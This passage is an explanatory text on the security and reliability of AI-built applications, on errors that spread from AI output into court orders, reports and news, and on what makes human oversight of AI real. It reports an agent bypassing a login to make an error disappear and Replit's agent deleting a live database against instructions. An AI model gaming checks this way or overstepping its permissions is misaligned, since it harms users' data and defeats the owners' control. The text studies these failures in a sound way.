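The clinic's manager accepted her application's code because the application worked when she tried it. Using an application reveals part of its quality, but some of the most serious defects are not visible on the screen.

### What use reveals

The manager can see by using the application that the page loads, that a message produces a summary and that a booking appears in the calendar. If a button does nothing, she will notice and ask for a repair. Other faults appear only when somebody does something unusual, such as typing a date by hand instead of picking it from a calendar, and she may not think to try that. She cannot learn from any amount of ordinary use whether the application stores passwords safely or whether a stranger could read her patients' messages.

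Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, argues that such defects slip through because users specify what to build but not what to exclude. Xie means files that should be left out of a published program, but the argument also applies to records that other people should not see. Professionals make this mistake too. In March 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, that worked normally but accidentally exposed about 512,000 lines of its source code, because the packaging settings did not exclude one large file.

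### A rule inside the database

In a traditional web application, the visitor's page requests data from a program on a server, which decides which records to fetch from the database. Popular AI builders often leave out this program, according to *Темний бік вайб-кодування*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site Highload. Instead, the visitor's page connects directly to a database service, such as Supabase or Firebase, using a key built into the page.

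Every visitor's page contains the same key, so a rule inside the database has to determine which records each visitor may read. For the clinic, the rule would be to return an appointment only if it belongs to the logged-in patient. Programmers call this row-level security, because the database applies the rule to each row of a table.

Suppose the database holds 2,000 appointments, three of which belong to one patient. When she logs in, the page requests and displays only those three. The rule prevents her from retrieving the other 1,997. Without it, the database will release them to anyone who requests them, but the manager sees the same screen either way because the patient's page doesn't request them.

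She could test for this without reading code if she knew the problem existed. Draftbit, which sells an application builder, publishes a guide in which the reader signs in as a second user and confirms that the first user's data stays private. Draftbit calls this "an easy check to skip when everything seems to be working". The tester has to look at what the database returns as well as at the screen, because the page may display only the right records even when the database also returns other users' records.

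### From 74,800 repositories to 200 applications

Deng and colleagues measured how common such defects are. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in projects, and found 74,800 repositories (project folders with a history of every change). They kept the 38,078 that looked like real applications, using criteria such as adequate documentation, at least 500 lines of code and at least ten recorded changes. Of these, they selected the 9,041 in which an AI had made the first change and at least 90% of all changes, and had written at least 90% of the lines.

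The collection contained 8,695 web applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code, and its recorded history covered just over eight days. For a security audit, the researchers randomly chose 200 of the 984 applications that were online and open to the public.

Two coding agents, one running a model from Anthropic and the other a model from OpenAI, each examined every application twice, with different security instructions. Their 800 reports contained 11,150 findings, and merging the duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether an attacker could exploit each candidate and attempted harmless tests on the live sites, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining case and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, counting only those that both judged exploitable.

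To check for flaws that the agents might have missed, the researchers also had two outside experts audit 20 applications without seeing the reports. Every flaw the experts found was already on the list.

### What the audit found

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the average across all 200 was about six. The researchers rated 18.47% of the vulnerabilities critical and 47.30% high. The 91% covers vulnerabilities of every severity, so the share of applications with a critical one could be lower.

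The largest category was broken access control, which lets people read or change things they have no right to. It accounted for 339 vulnerabilities and affected 64% of the applications. A missing database rule is one example. One affected application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information. It also had a flaw that could have let an outsider take full control of its server.

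Small applications had fewer vulnerabilities than large ones but more per line of code. Those with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1, or 0.85 per thousand lines, and those with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4, or 0.22 per thousand. The manager therefore can't assume that her application is safe just because it does only two things.

The sample probably doesn't represent builders like her very well. Every application came from a public GitHub repository. People who publish documented code there are likely to be more technical than a clinic manager, especially if they use Claude Code, which runs from a command line. But Deng and colleagues found similarly high rates in the Claude Code and Lovable groups, so the result doesn't depend on one product.

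### How the vulnerabilities arose

Two of the researchers read the code, comments and change history behind each vulnerability to find the causes. They identified eight failure modes in three classes. In a memory defect, the agent loses track of a security requirement as the project grows. In an objective defect, making something work takes priority over making it safe. In a knowledge defect, neither the agent nor the user applies a rule that the application needs.

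| Class | Failure mode | Example | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | A new access check covers new functions but not eleven older ones | 110 (9.3%) |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | A comment says to add the password check later, and nobody does | 50 (4.2%) |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The code disguises secret access tokens in a way suitable only for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) |
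| Objective | Function-fix side effects | To get past a login error, the agent adds a way around the login | 100 (8.4%) |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The project's instructions call for hiding a secret key with a simple cipher | 9 (0.8%) |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist, then carries on without encryption | 13 (1.1%) |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code puts text from outside into a page without making it harmless first | 658 (55.5%) |
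| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent leaves it to the user to keep a database backup private, and the user publishes it | 72 (6.1%) |

Several of these failures would look like success to someone who only uses the application. If the login never checks passwords, a user who types the right one still gets in. If the agent removes an error message by bypassing the login, the builder sees that the error she asked it to fix is gone.

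More than half the vulnerabilities fall under hidden security rules, the category for requirements that the request didn't mention and the agent didn't add. The category is weaker evidence of why those requirements were missing, because the researchers could identify an insecure instruction only if it survived in the repository or its comments. Some of the flaws they attributed to the agent may therefore have come from a user's request.

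### Which instructions and tools helped

Deng and colleagues then tested whether different working conditions would prevent these flaws. They chose 70 vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and gave an agent the same task again. They left out hallucinations, which are hard to reproduce. In the baseline condition, GPT-5.6-Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model at the time, received a short request like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other conditions changed one thing, and they ran every task three times under each condition.

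| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
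| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% |

Mentioning production cut the rate by more than half, which is the most useful result for the manager because she can do it without any technical knowledge. Asking for well-structured code or a review made so little difference that it could be due to chance. The detailed technical requests did worst. According to Deng and colleagues, the agents followed these requests more literally, which left less room for their own judgement about security. The researchers advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand.

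They also advise users to ask for a check of unfinished tasks, logins, permissions, inputs and secrets before publishing. This request is more specific than the request for a review in their experiment, so it may work better, but they didn't test it.

The experiment measured only whether the original flaw came back, and an agent could avoid that flaw but introduce another. The researchers chose tasks on which something had already gone wrong, and the original agents might also have avoided many of these flaws on a second attempt, so the baseline rate doesn't mean that GPT-5.6-Terra is four times safer than the agents that built the applications. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, three runs with the same setup produced both safe and unsafe code.

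In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent's output mentioned the risk. The agent often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. A programmer might act on a comment in the code, but the manager will never open the file that contains it.

### The missing comparison with human programmers

Deng and colleagues did not audit a matching group of applications written by people, but they do cite figures from OWASP, an organisation that tracks security risks in web applications. Broken access control affects 3.74% of applications in OWASP's data, compared with 64% in their sample. The researchers warn against comparing the two directly because the data and detection methods differ so much. Four AI audits of each application, followed by human review, might find many more flaws in anyone's code than OWASP's sources did.

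The study is therefore strong evidence that vulnerabilities are common in these applications, but it can't show how many of them a human programmer would have avoided. Other evidence suggests some difference between AI-generated and human-written code. Xie cites an analysis by CodeRabbit, which sells code review tools and so has an interest in the result, that found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code. The analysis compared pieces of code rather than finished applications. Jha and colleagues cite research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security, even though they could read the code they accepted.

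A fair test would have programmers and vibe coders build the same applications, then put them all through the same audit. Even that might not answer the manager's question, because without the AI she might have kept the old inbox and a receptionist instead of hiring a programmer. If a patient's messages become public, it hardly matters to the patient whether a professional would have made the same mistake.

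### Applications that exposed their users

An official vulnerability record from 2025, CVE-2025-48757, describes the missing database rule on real sites. According to Deng and colleagues, databases behind sites generated by Lovable had insufficient row-level security, so attackers could reach users' data without logging in. The vulnerability's severity score is 9.3 out of 10. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation by Palmer and others that found misconfigurations exposing sensitive data in more than 170 Lovable applications.

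Wiz, a cloud security company, reported a similar defect in February 2026 in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder had said he wrote none of its code. Outsiders could access the database, which contained email addresses and private messages.

An agent can also do damage directly. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it not to make changes. Users can easily notice a deleted database, unlike a missing rule, but they notice it only after the data is gone.

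The German security firm Crissy Field searched for open databases on a larger scale. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that stored their data with Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in. This is not necessarily a defect, since some records, such as a shop's product list, are meant to be public. But 7,403 sites, or about 21% of those examined, sent records that included email addresses. Some of these may be public contact details, so the number of real leaks is uncertain.

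Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that one service provider's database exposed more than 1,000 passport records. A property management company exposed AI-written summaries of internal emails about its tenants and owners, which are uncomfortably similar to what the clinic stores.

### One scan, several versions

Press reports of another scan are hard to reconcile. RedAccess, an Israeli security firm, was looking for AI tools that employees use without their employers' permission. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information*, which retells an article in Wired, says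 that 5,000 applications had almost no security and that 40% of these exposed sensitive data. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that more than 5,000 applications exposed sensitive data.

If the 40% refers to the 5,000 applications, about 2,000 exposed sensitive data, which is less than half of what the other two versions imply. That is 0.5% of the 380,000 assets, compared with 1.3% under the other versions. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many vibe-coded applications are insecure, because the 380,000 may include many pages that their makers wanted the public to see, and the reports don't say how thoroughly RedAccess examined the rest. The scan does establish that thousands of applications were open when they probably shouldn't have been. Axios independently verified several, including one that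 listed a shipping company's expected vessels.

### What the platforms reply

According to Futurism, Lovable told Wired that it gives builders the tools to build securely, but that "how an app is configured is ultimately the creator's responsibility". Wix, which owns Base44, also attributed the exposures to how users had configured their applications. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that some users had published applications that should have been private, and that they could make them private with one click. According to Highload, the three companies complained that they had too little time to respond, but none denied that the applications were open. Netlify did not reply.

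Masad's answer addresses whether an application is public or private, which is an ordinary choice that a builder can see, although Axios reports that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting. A missing rule inside the database is harder to spot, because a builder who has never heard of row-level security doesn't know that there is anything to configure. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, gave the example of his mother, who uses Lovable and whom he doesn't expect to think about access roles.

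Lovable responded to Crissy Field's findings by saying that the problem affects Supabase users across the industry. A count by another security company, UpGuard, gives this some support. Cybernews reports that UpGuard examined about 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase and found 16,326 databases with tables that outsiders could read. More than half showed signs of personal data. But the count may include many Lovable applications, so it doesn't show whether those are less secure than the rest.

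### An application for school trips

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes a more successful project. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development, wanted an application to manage school trips. She wrote most of a detailed description of it in Romanian, covering things such as class sizes, pupils' ages and unpaid fees. Her co-author, Christian Mancas, a database specialist, added four technical requirements, including one that keeps linked records consistent. Google AI Studio produced the application in about seven minutes.

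Much of the application worked. Its text was in excellent Romanian. It rejected duplicate pupils, offered only eligible children when a teacher enrolled someone in a class, and correctly moved whole groups of pupils into a class. The expert considered the database design nearly perfect.

The two then tested the application for more than 24 hours in total. He examined the database and its queries, and she tested how the application behaved. They found that the calendar prevented users from choosing a birth date before 2013, but users could still type in an earlier date or one in the future. They could also move a trip to the year 1. One table had lost a column heading, so the other headings stood above the wrong figures. A list of pupils with unpaid fees included every child enrolled in a trip.

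Testing revealed faults in the application, but Mancas and Mancas leave the repairs and the retest to a later paper, so the study does not show that testing made the application work. They conclude that the code enforces all the rules they requested, although in their own tests, typed dates got around two of them. They also report no security test. The test version contained invented pupils, but a school would enter real children's names and birth dates, and the study does not show who could read them.

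The case still supports a modest version of the optimistic view. A teacher can describe what she needs better than a programmer who has never organised a school trip, and patient testing by someone who knows the work can find many faults without any knowledge of code. But the testing took about 200 times as long as generating the application. The expert built his own version for comparison in about four hours, although that version would have needed testing too.

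### Where this way of building fits

Waseem and colleagues, who have built prototypes this way themselves, consider vibe coding well suited to trying out ideas, mock-ups, early prototypes and internal tools. In such projects, speed matters more than long-term stability, and a failure usually does little harm. Internal tools still need some caution, because an application meant only for employees may be open to the whole internet.

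They saw what happens when a project outgrows the prototype while building a tool for analysing code. They had a first version within minutes, but its results failed to display correctly, so they asked the AI for repairs. Each attempt added hundreds of lines without fixing the fault. They eventually found, by reading the code, that two parts of the program exchanged data in incompatible ways. The clinic's manager could not have done that, and would have had to keep asking for repairs or find someone who could.

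She can safely test bookings and summaries with invented patients for as long as she likes. Crissy Field recommends that an expert review an application's access permissions before it handles confidential data. At the clinic, the expert would check who can read each table before the first real message arrives, which is much less work than reading thousands of lines of code.

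## Errors that enter records, news and official decisions

An expert can keep strangers out of the clinic's database, but that doesn't correct a wrong summary stored in it. Months later, a colleague of the doctor may open the file of the patient whose chest felt tight on the stairs and read only that she needed more tablets.

An information process is a sequence in which people or machines produce statements, check them, store them, pass them on and act on them. Someone who asks an AI system a single question knows what she asked and that an AI wrote the reply, and she can ask again. But in an information process, other people rely on the record later, usually without having seen how it was made. Errors can build up as they do in an automated chain, but the steps may be months apart and in different institutions.

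### How a statement loses its origin

Suppose the colleague refers the patient to a specialist. The file mentions no chest symptoms, so he writes "no chest symptoms reported" in the referral letter. The omission has become a statement, and the specialist will assume that somebody asked the patient about chest symptoms. To discover the mistake, she would have to trace the letter to the file, the file to the summary and the summary to the original message.

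*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, describes how Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini attributed its answer to a satirical Radio France segment, but the link led to another news organisation's video, which contained none of the information. Gemini attributed a further claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page credited "some media outlets" and referred to a Le Monde article that only subscribers can read.

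Even a correct link helps only readers who follow it. UA.News' *34.6% of Russian AI responses in Latvia cited hostile sources* summarises a NATO research centre's study of AI answers to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Of 773 answers that relied on certain Russian state media, only 42 named them in the main text. For the rest, readers would have had to check the links to learn where the material came from. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the answers repeated disinformation.

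In a survey covered in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Some of that gap probably exists because fewer people get news from chatbots.

### When copies look like confirmation

Readers who can't trace a statement often look for a second source. This works if the sources are independent. Suppose a reader considers a statement equally likely to be true or false, and each source is right 90% of the time. One source that supports the statement makes the odds 9 to 1 in its favour. For k independent sources:

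odds = 9ᵏ to 1

Three independent sources give odds of 729 to 1 that a statement is true. If two of them copied the first, the odds are only 9 to 1, so the statement has a one in ten chance of being false. A reader who can't see the copying will be far too confident.

A user can also create false confirmation by accident if she misremembers a detail and the chatbot repeats it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* by slightly altering the facts in questions about recent news. Models that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of the altered ones right. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

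### A divorce order that cited two invented cases

An official signature can also make a copied statement look confirmed. In April 2022, Nimat Shahid's husband filed for divorce in the US state of Georgia. He notified her only by public notice, and the court granted the divorce that July. Shahid said she had moved to Texas. In October 2023, she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. The appeal decision, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), describes what followed.

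The husband's lawyer opposed the request in a response citing two court decisions that don't exist. The lawyer could have caught the error by looking the decisions up before filing, and Shahid's side could have done the same when the response arrived.

The trial court denied the request in an order that cited the same two cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, which is common practice in many state courts according to *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025), an article on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. A DeKalb County judge signed the order (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Searching for the two cases before signing would have revealed the problem.

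When the judge signed the order, the citations gained authority because they went from being one side's argument in the response to being the court's own reasons. Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that a trial court followed the law if they have no transcript of the hearing. There was no transcript here, but Shahid overcame that presumption by pointing out that neither case existed.

Her objection gave the husband's lawyer another chance to correct the mistake. Instead, the lawyer ignored the objection in the appeal brief, where 11 of the 15 citations referred to cases that didn't exist or had nothing to do with the argument. The lawyer cited one of them to support a demand for legal fees.

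In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. The judges made no finding on who or what had put the invented cases into the order, and wrote that they could only speculate that AI had written the brief. They noted that the share of bogus citations, 73%, was consistent with a study in which older language models gave false answers to at least 75% of questions about a court's core ruling. This is weak evidence that AI wrote the brief, because answering such a question wrongly is different from inventing a case.

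Shahid had a strong reason to check the case citations, which anyone can look up. If the order had misdescribed a real decision, she would have had to read that decision to find out. A person who couldn't afford to appeal might have had to accept the order in either case.

Georgia's courts have since dealt with at least two more such orders. A prosecutor drafted one that denied a criminal defendant a new trial and cited fake cases. The state's Supreme Court cancelled the order and suspended her right to practise before it, according to the opinion in Payne v. State, published on FindLaw. EDRM's *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) quotes a June 2026 decision on another lawyer-drafted order, in which the trial judge had missed at least one invented case.

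Estimates of how often lawyers file invented citations are poor. The Volokh Conspiracy article said that there had "likely been hundreds" of such filings in American courts by July 2025, which is a rough guess and now out of date. Even a better count would miss the citations that nobody noticed, since courts can't report them. The count can also rise because judges look harder or because more lawyers use AI. Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers wrote with AI, which they don't generally disclose.

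### False references in a government report

In December 2024, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Deloitte compared the computer system with the policy and rules it was supposed to apply, and found widespread problems in a report dated 4 July 2025.

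The report also cited academic papers that don't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Paoli (2025) in Fortune. Deloitte could have caught these errors before delivering the report, and the department could have caught them before publishing it, but outsiders found them. Emails later released by the department (DEWR) include an enquiry from a journalist who had heard about the errors from a welfare academic. The Australian Financial Review published the academics' suspicions on 22 August, and five days later the department forwarded a second enquiry, about court cases cited in the report.

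Deloitte agreed to refund part of the $290,000 fee. The department replaced the report with a version dated 26 September, describing the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". In February 2026 the department replaced that version to make further corrections.

False references don't necessarily make a report's findings wrong. Deloitte had examined the computer system itself, so any software faults it found didn't depend on the footnotes. The quotation matters more, because a reader might use it to judge whether the penalties were lawful. Readers had no public warning for seven weeks after the date of the report, and replacing the file online doesn't correct copies already downloaded or quoted.

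### When published errors become sources

An AI system can repeat published errors that it learned in training or found by searching the web as it answers. Errors reach its answers faster through search, because the system can use a page soon after it appears.

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg tested this by inventing an eye disease, "bixonimania", and putting fake papers about it online. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident database, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot treated the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* also reports that chatbots treated the hoax as fact, even though it was "painfully obvious".

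*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, reports that three researchers in India also cited the fake papers as genuine in an article in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. They may have found the papers through a chatbot or not read them closely, but the journal's reviewers missed the problem too. Until the journal retracted the article, a doctor who doubted a chatbot's answer could have found a peer-reviewed source that seemed to confirm it, although both came from the same hoax.

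The experiment shows that an error can take this route, but can't show how often this happens. An invented disease is also an unusually easy way to fool a search, because there are no genuine papers about it to contradict the fake ones.

Publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop models from repeating a false claim. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims circulating online, and some repeated them even after it had published its fact-checks. This may be because the models didn't find the right page. In Suzgun and colleagues' tests, over 70% of errors arose because a model found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When a model found a correct source, it nearly always answered correctly.

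### Training on AI text

Errors can also return through training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text that the previous one had written. After several generations the output degenerated into repetitive nonsense, an effect they called "model collapse".

Rare content tends to disappear first. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If it writes a thousand documents, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a new model trained only on those documents would have no information about the disease, and neither would any later model in the series.

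The result depends on discarding the original text. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found much less damage when they kept a tenth of it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept all the earlier data, adding each generation's output to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved how the test error E grows over n generations, starting from E₁:

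replacing the data: E = n × E₁

adding to the data: E ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original error if each generation replaces the data, but at most about 1.55 times if the data accumulate. With accumulated data, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many generations follow.

This is a good reason to doubt that models will inevitably decay, since developers can keep the text they already have. But they need new text to teach a model about recent events, and they can't always tell whether a person wrote it. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which found that AI had written at least part of about 9% of new articles, usually without disclosure.

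That figure shows that AI text is entering the supply, but not that it is making models worse. Chatbots have become better at answering questions about recent news, though much of that may be due to better search. A particular false statement can enter the training data even if model collapse never happens, and keeping all the old data doesn't remove it.

### How often AI answers about the news are wrong

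The best-known error rates come from the EBU study. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

The 45% figure includes more than false answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini raised the average, with problems in 76% of its answers, compared with about a third for the other three. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The journalists also had a stake in the result, because AI answers compete with their employers for readers.

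The BBC had run a similar test before, and the share of its own answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. There seems to have been no third round. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Newer studies by other researchers are more favourable. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports from the same day. Four chatbots got more than 90% right, and GPT-5 got 85%. Without answer options, the best systems scored 11 to 13 points lower. All six did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. BBC reports are easy to find online, so the chatbots would probably do worse on questions about small local papers' reports.

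*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) used a language model to check AI news summaries against their source articles, and found that an average of 82.8% of sentences were fully supported. The paper presents this as better than earlier audits by people had suggested, but those audits judged whole answers rather than sentences. If each sentence has an independent 82.8% chance of being fully supported, 61% of five-sentence summaries will contain at least one that isn't. How reliable AI summaries look therefore depends partly on which unit is counted.

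### Whether AI adds to the total

None of these studies rated newspaper articles or people's own summaries in the same way, so they can't show whether AI makes matters worse. People made and copied mistakes long before chatbots existed. The Georgia order in the June 2026 decision also misquoted real cases and applied the wrong body of law, mistakes that lawyers can make without AI.

The number of errors that people end up relying on depends on the number of documents N, the share e that contain an error, and the share d of those errors that somebody catches in time:

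surviving errors = N × e × (1 − d)

AI can lower the error rate in an office's reports and still increase the number of faulty reports that its staff miss. Suppose an office writes 1,000 reports a year, 5% contain an error, and its staff catch half of these. That leaves 25 faulty reports. With AI, the office writes 3,000 reports a year, and 3% contain an error. If the staff still catch half of these, 45 faulty reports remain. If they catch only a third because they have more to read, 60 remain.

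NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares AI with ordinary search results. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard gave chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false claims from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time, and let them pass unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary results. People who switch from searching to a chatbot may therefore see fewer of these falsehoods, while those who read only the summaries may see more.

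The chatbots did better on this test than on Suzgun and colleagues' altered questions, perhaps because other people had already refuted many of the propaganda claims. The test measured what the tools displayed, which may differ from what a person believes after comparing several links.

Researchers could draw random samples of signed court orders from before 2022 and from 2026, and look up every citation. If invented cases had become more common while the rate of other citation errors had stayed the same, AI would be the likely cause. The audit would also find errors that no opposing party had noticed, which counts of reported cases leave out.

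The clinic could have its receptionist and the application summarise the same messages, and ask a clinician to compare both summaries with the originals without knowing who wrote which. If the receptionist leaves out something important in 4% of messages and the application in 2%, the clinic would need roughly 1,100 messages, about a month's worth, for a good chance of detecting the difference. Even if the application omits less, it might not be safer, because the doctor may check a fluent summary against the original message less often than a hurried handwritten note, and so might catch fewer of the application's errors.

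## What counts as human control, and whether review achieves it

A wrong summary does less harm if somebody notices it soon enough. That person needs time to check the summary, the patient's message to compare it with, and a way to change the booking. Human oversight means supervision by a person who can understand, question, override and stop what an AI system does. An arrangement can be called human oversight even if the person supervising cannot do some of these things.

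### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

A person can oversee an AI system by approving each output before it takes effect, by monitoring the process and intervening when something looks wrong, or by setting goals and limits beforehand and reviewing the results as a whole.

The clinic's application could hold each appointment until the receptionist clicks "approve", or book each one after ten minutes unless she stops it. Alternatively, the manager could tell it never to book a routine appointment for anyone who mentions chest pain, and read a sample of the summaries every Friday.

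*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies such arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. It compares someone who approves outputs to a gate, because the process stops without her, and someone who monitors them to a switch, because the process runs until she changes it. If the receptionist has to approve each booking and goes home ill, no patient gets an appointment. If she only monitors the bookings, they all go through, including the wrong ones. Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for the person who approves and "human on the loop" for the person who monitors, though other writers use both terms loosely.

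The manager's Friday reading comes too late to change appointments patients have already attended, so it mainly improves later ones. Her rule about chest pain applies in advance, but only if the application recognises chest pain when a patient writes that her chest feels tight on the stairs. Baum and Laux think limits set in advance may still work where agents act too fast for anyone to watch. For example, a person can adjust the sensitivity of a self-driving car's emergency braking beforehand, even though nobody can correct the braking as it happens.

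### Why a required approval can control nothing

Suppose the receptionist approves every summary without reading it. She is necessary to every booking, because no appointment is made without her click. But she approves faulty summaries as well as good ones, so her presence doesn't affect which appointments patients get. Baum and Laux's paper centres on this difference between being necessary to an output and being able to correct it, and a required approval ensures only the first.

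Conversely, a nurse who monitors the bookings can be in control even if she stops none of them all day, as long as she would have stopped a dangerous one. But on a day without errors, the record would be the same if she had been distracted.

Baum and Laux go further and argue that an overseer, as such, is never a necessary step in the process. A doctor who reads every message and rejects the bad summaries would seem to be a counterexample. They accept that one person can both oversee the process and carry out a necessary step in it, but warn that someone who has to keep the work moving may lose the distance she needs to criticise it. The disagreement is largely about whether to call the doctor's review oversight. In practice, the clinic can't use a log of approvals to prove that anyone checked the summaries, because the log records only clicks.

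The paper also discusses whether a person's judgement is independent of the system's. In one example, a clinician supervises an early-warning system in an intensive care unit for so long that her sense of danger comes to match the system's. She can still override it, but will probably find it harder to notice what it regularly misses. The clinic's doctor could be in a similar position after a year of reading only summaries, because her idea of what patients usually report would come from the application.

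### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and note that the term still has no agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

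A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons and facts that matter in the situation, so that it would have behaved differently had they been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure to meet this condition with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. It had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

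The clinic's reason for seeing a patient quickly is that a symptom might be dangerous. If the patient with the tight chest had asked only for tablets, a routine appointment would have been right, but she also mentioned her chest, so the booking should have changed. An application that responds only to the first complaint in a message fails this condition. It would still have passed the manager's trial, because each of the manager's five messages contained only one complaint.

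The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Her understanding can come well before the event, just as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash goes back to the decision to drink.

This condition can fail even when everybody means well. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The clinic would have the same problem if the model developer knew that summaries tend to drop details but the manager who accepts responsibility for the application believed the summaries were complete.

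Neither condition requires anyone to watch every decision, and a system that meets both may still serve a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people also have to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. For instance, the manager wants fewer phone calls, but the patient wants to see a doctor this week.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and derives four conditions that the human overseer must meet to achieve it.

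Causal power is the overseer's ability to change the system or its effects. She has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option" if her stop button doesn't work or her workplace ignores her objections. Epistemic access means that she understands the situation well enough to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Self-control means that she can decide on an action and carry it out. She may lack it if she is exhausted or so bored by the job that her mind wanders. Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests due weight.

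Each condition is necessary, so training an overseer does not make up for a missing stop button. Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer whose organisation has not given her these therefore does not deserve blame for failing to reduce the risk, even if she was appointed to do so.

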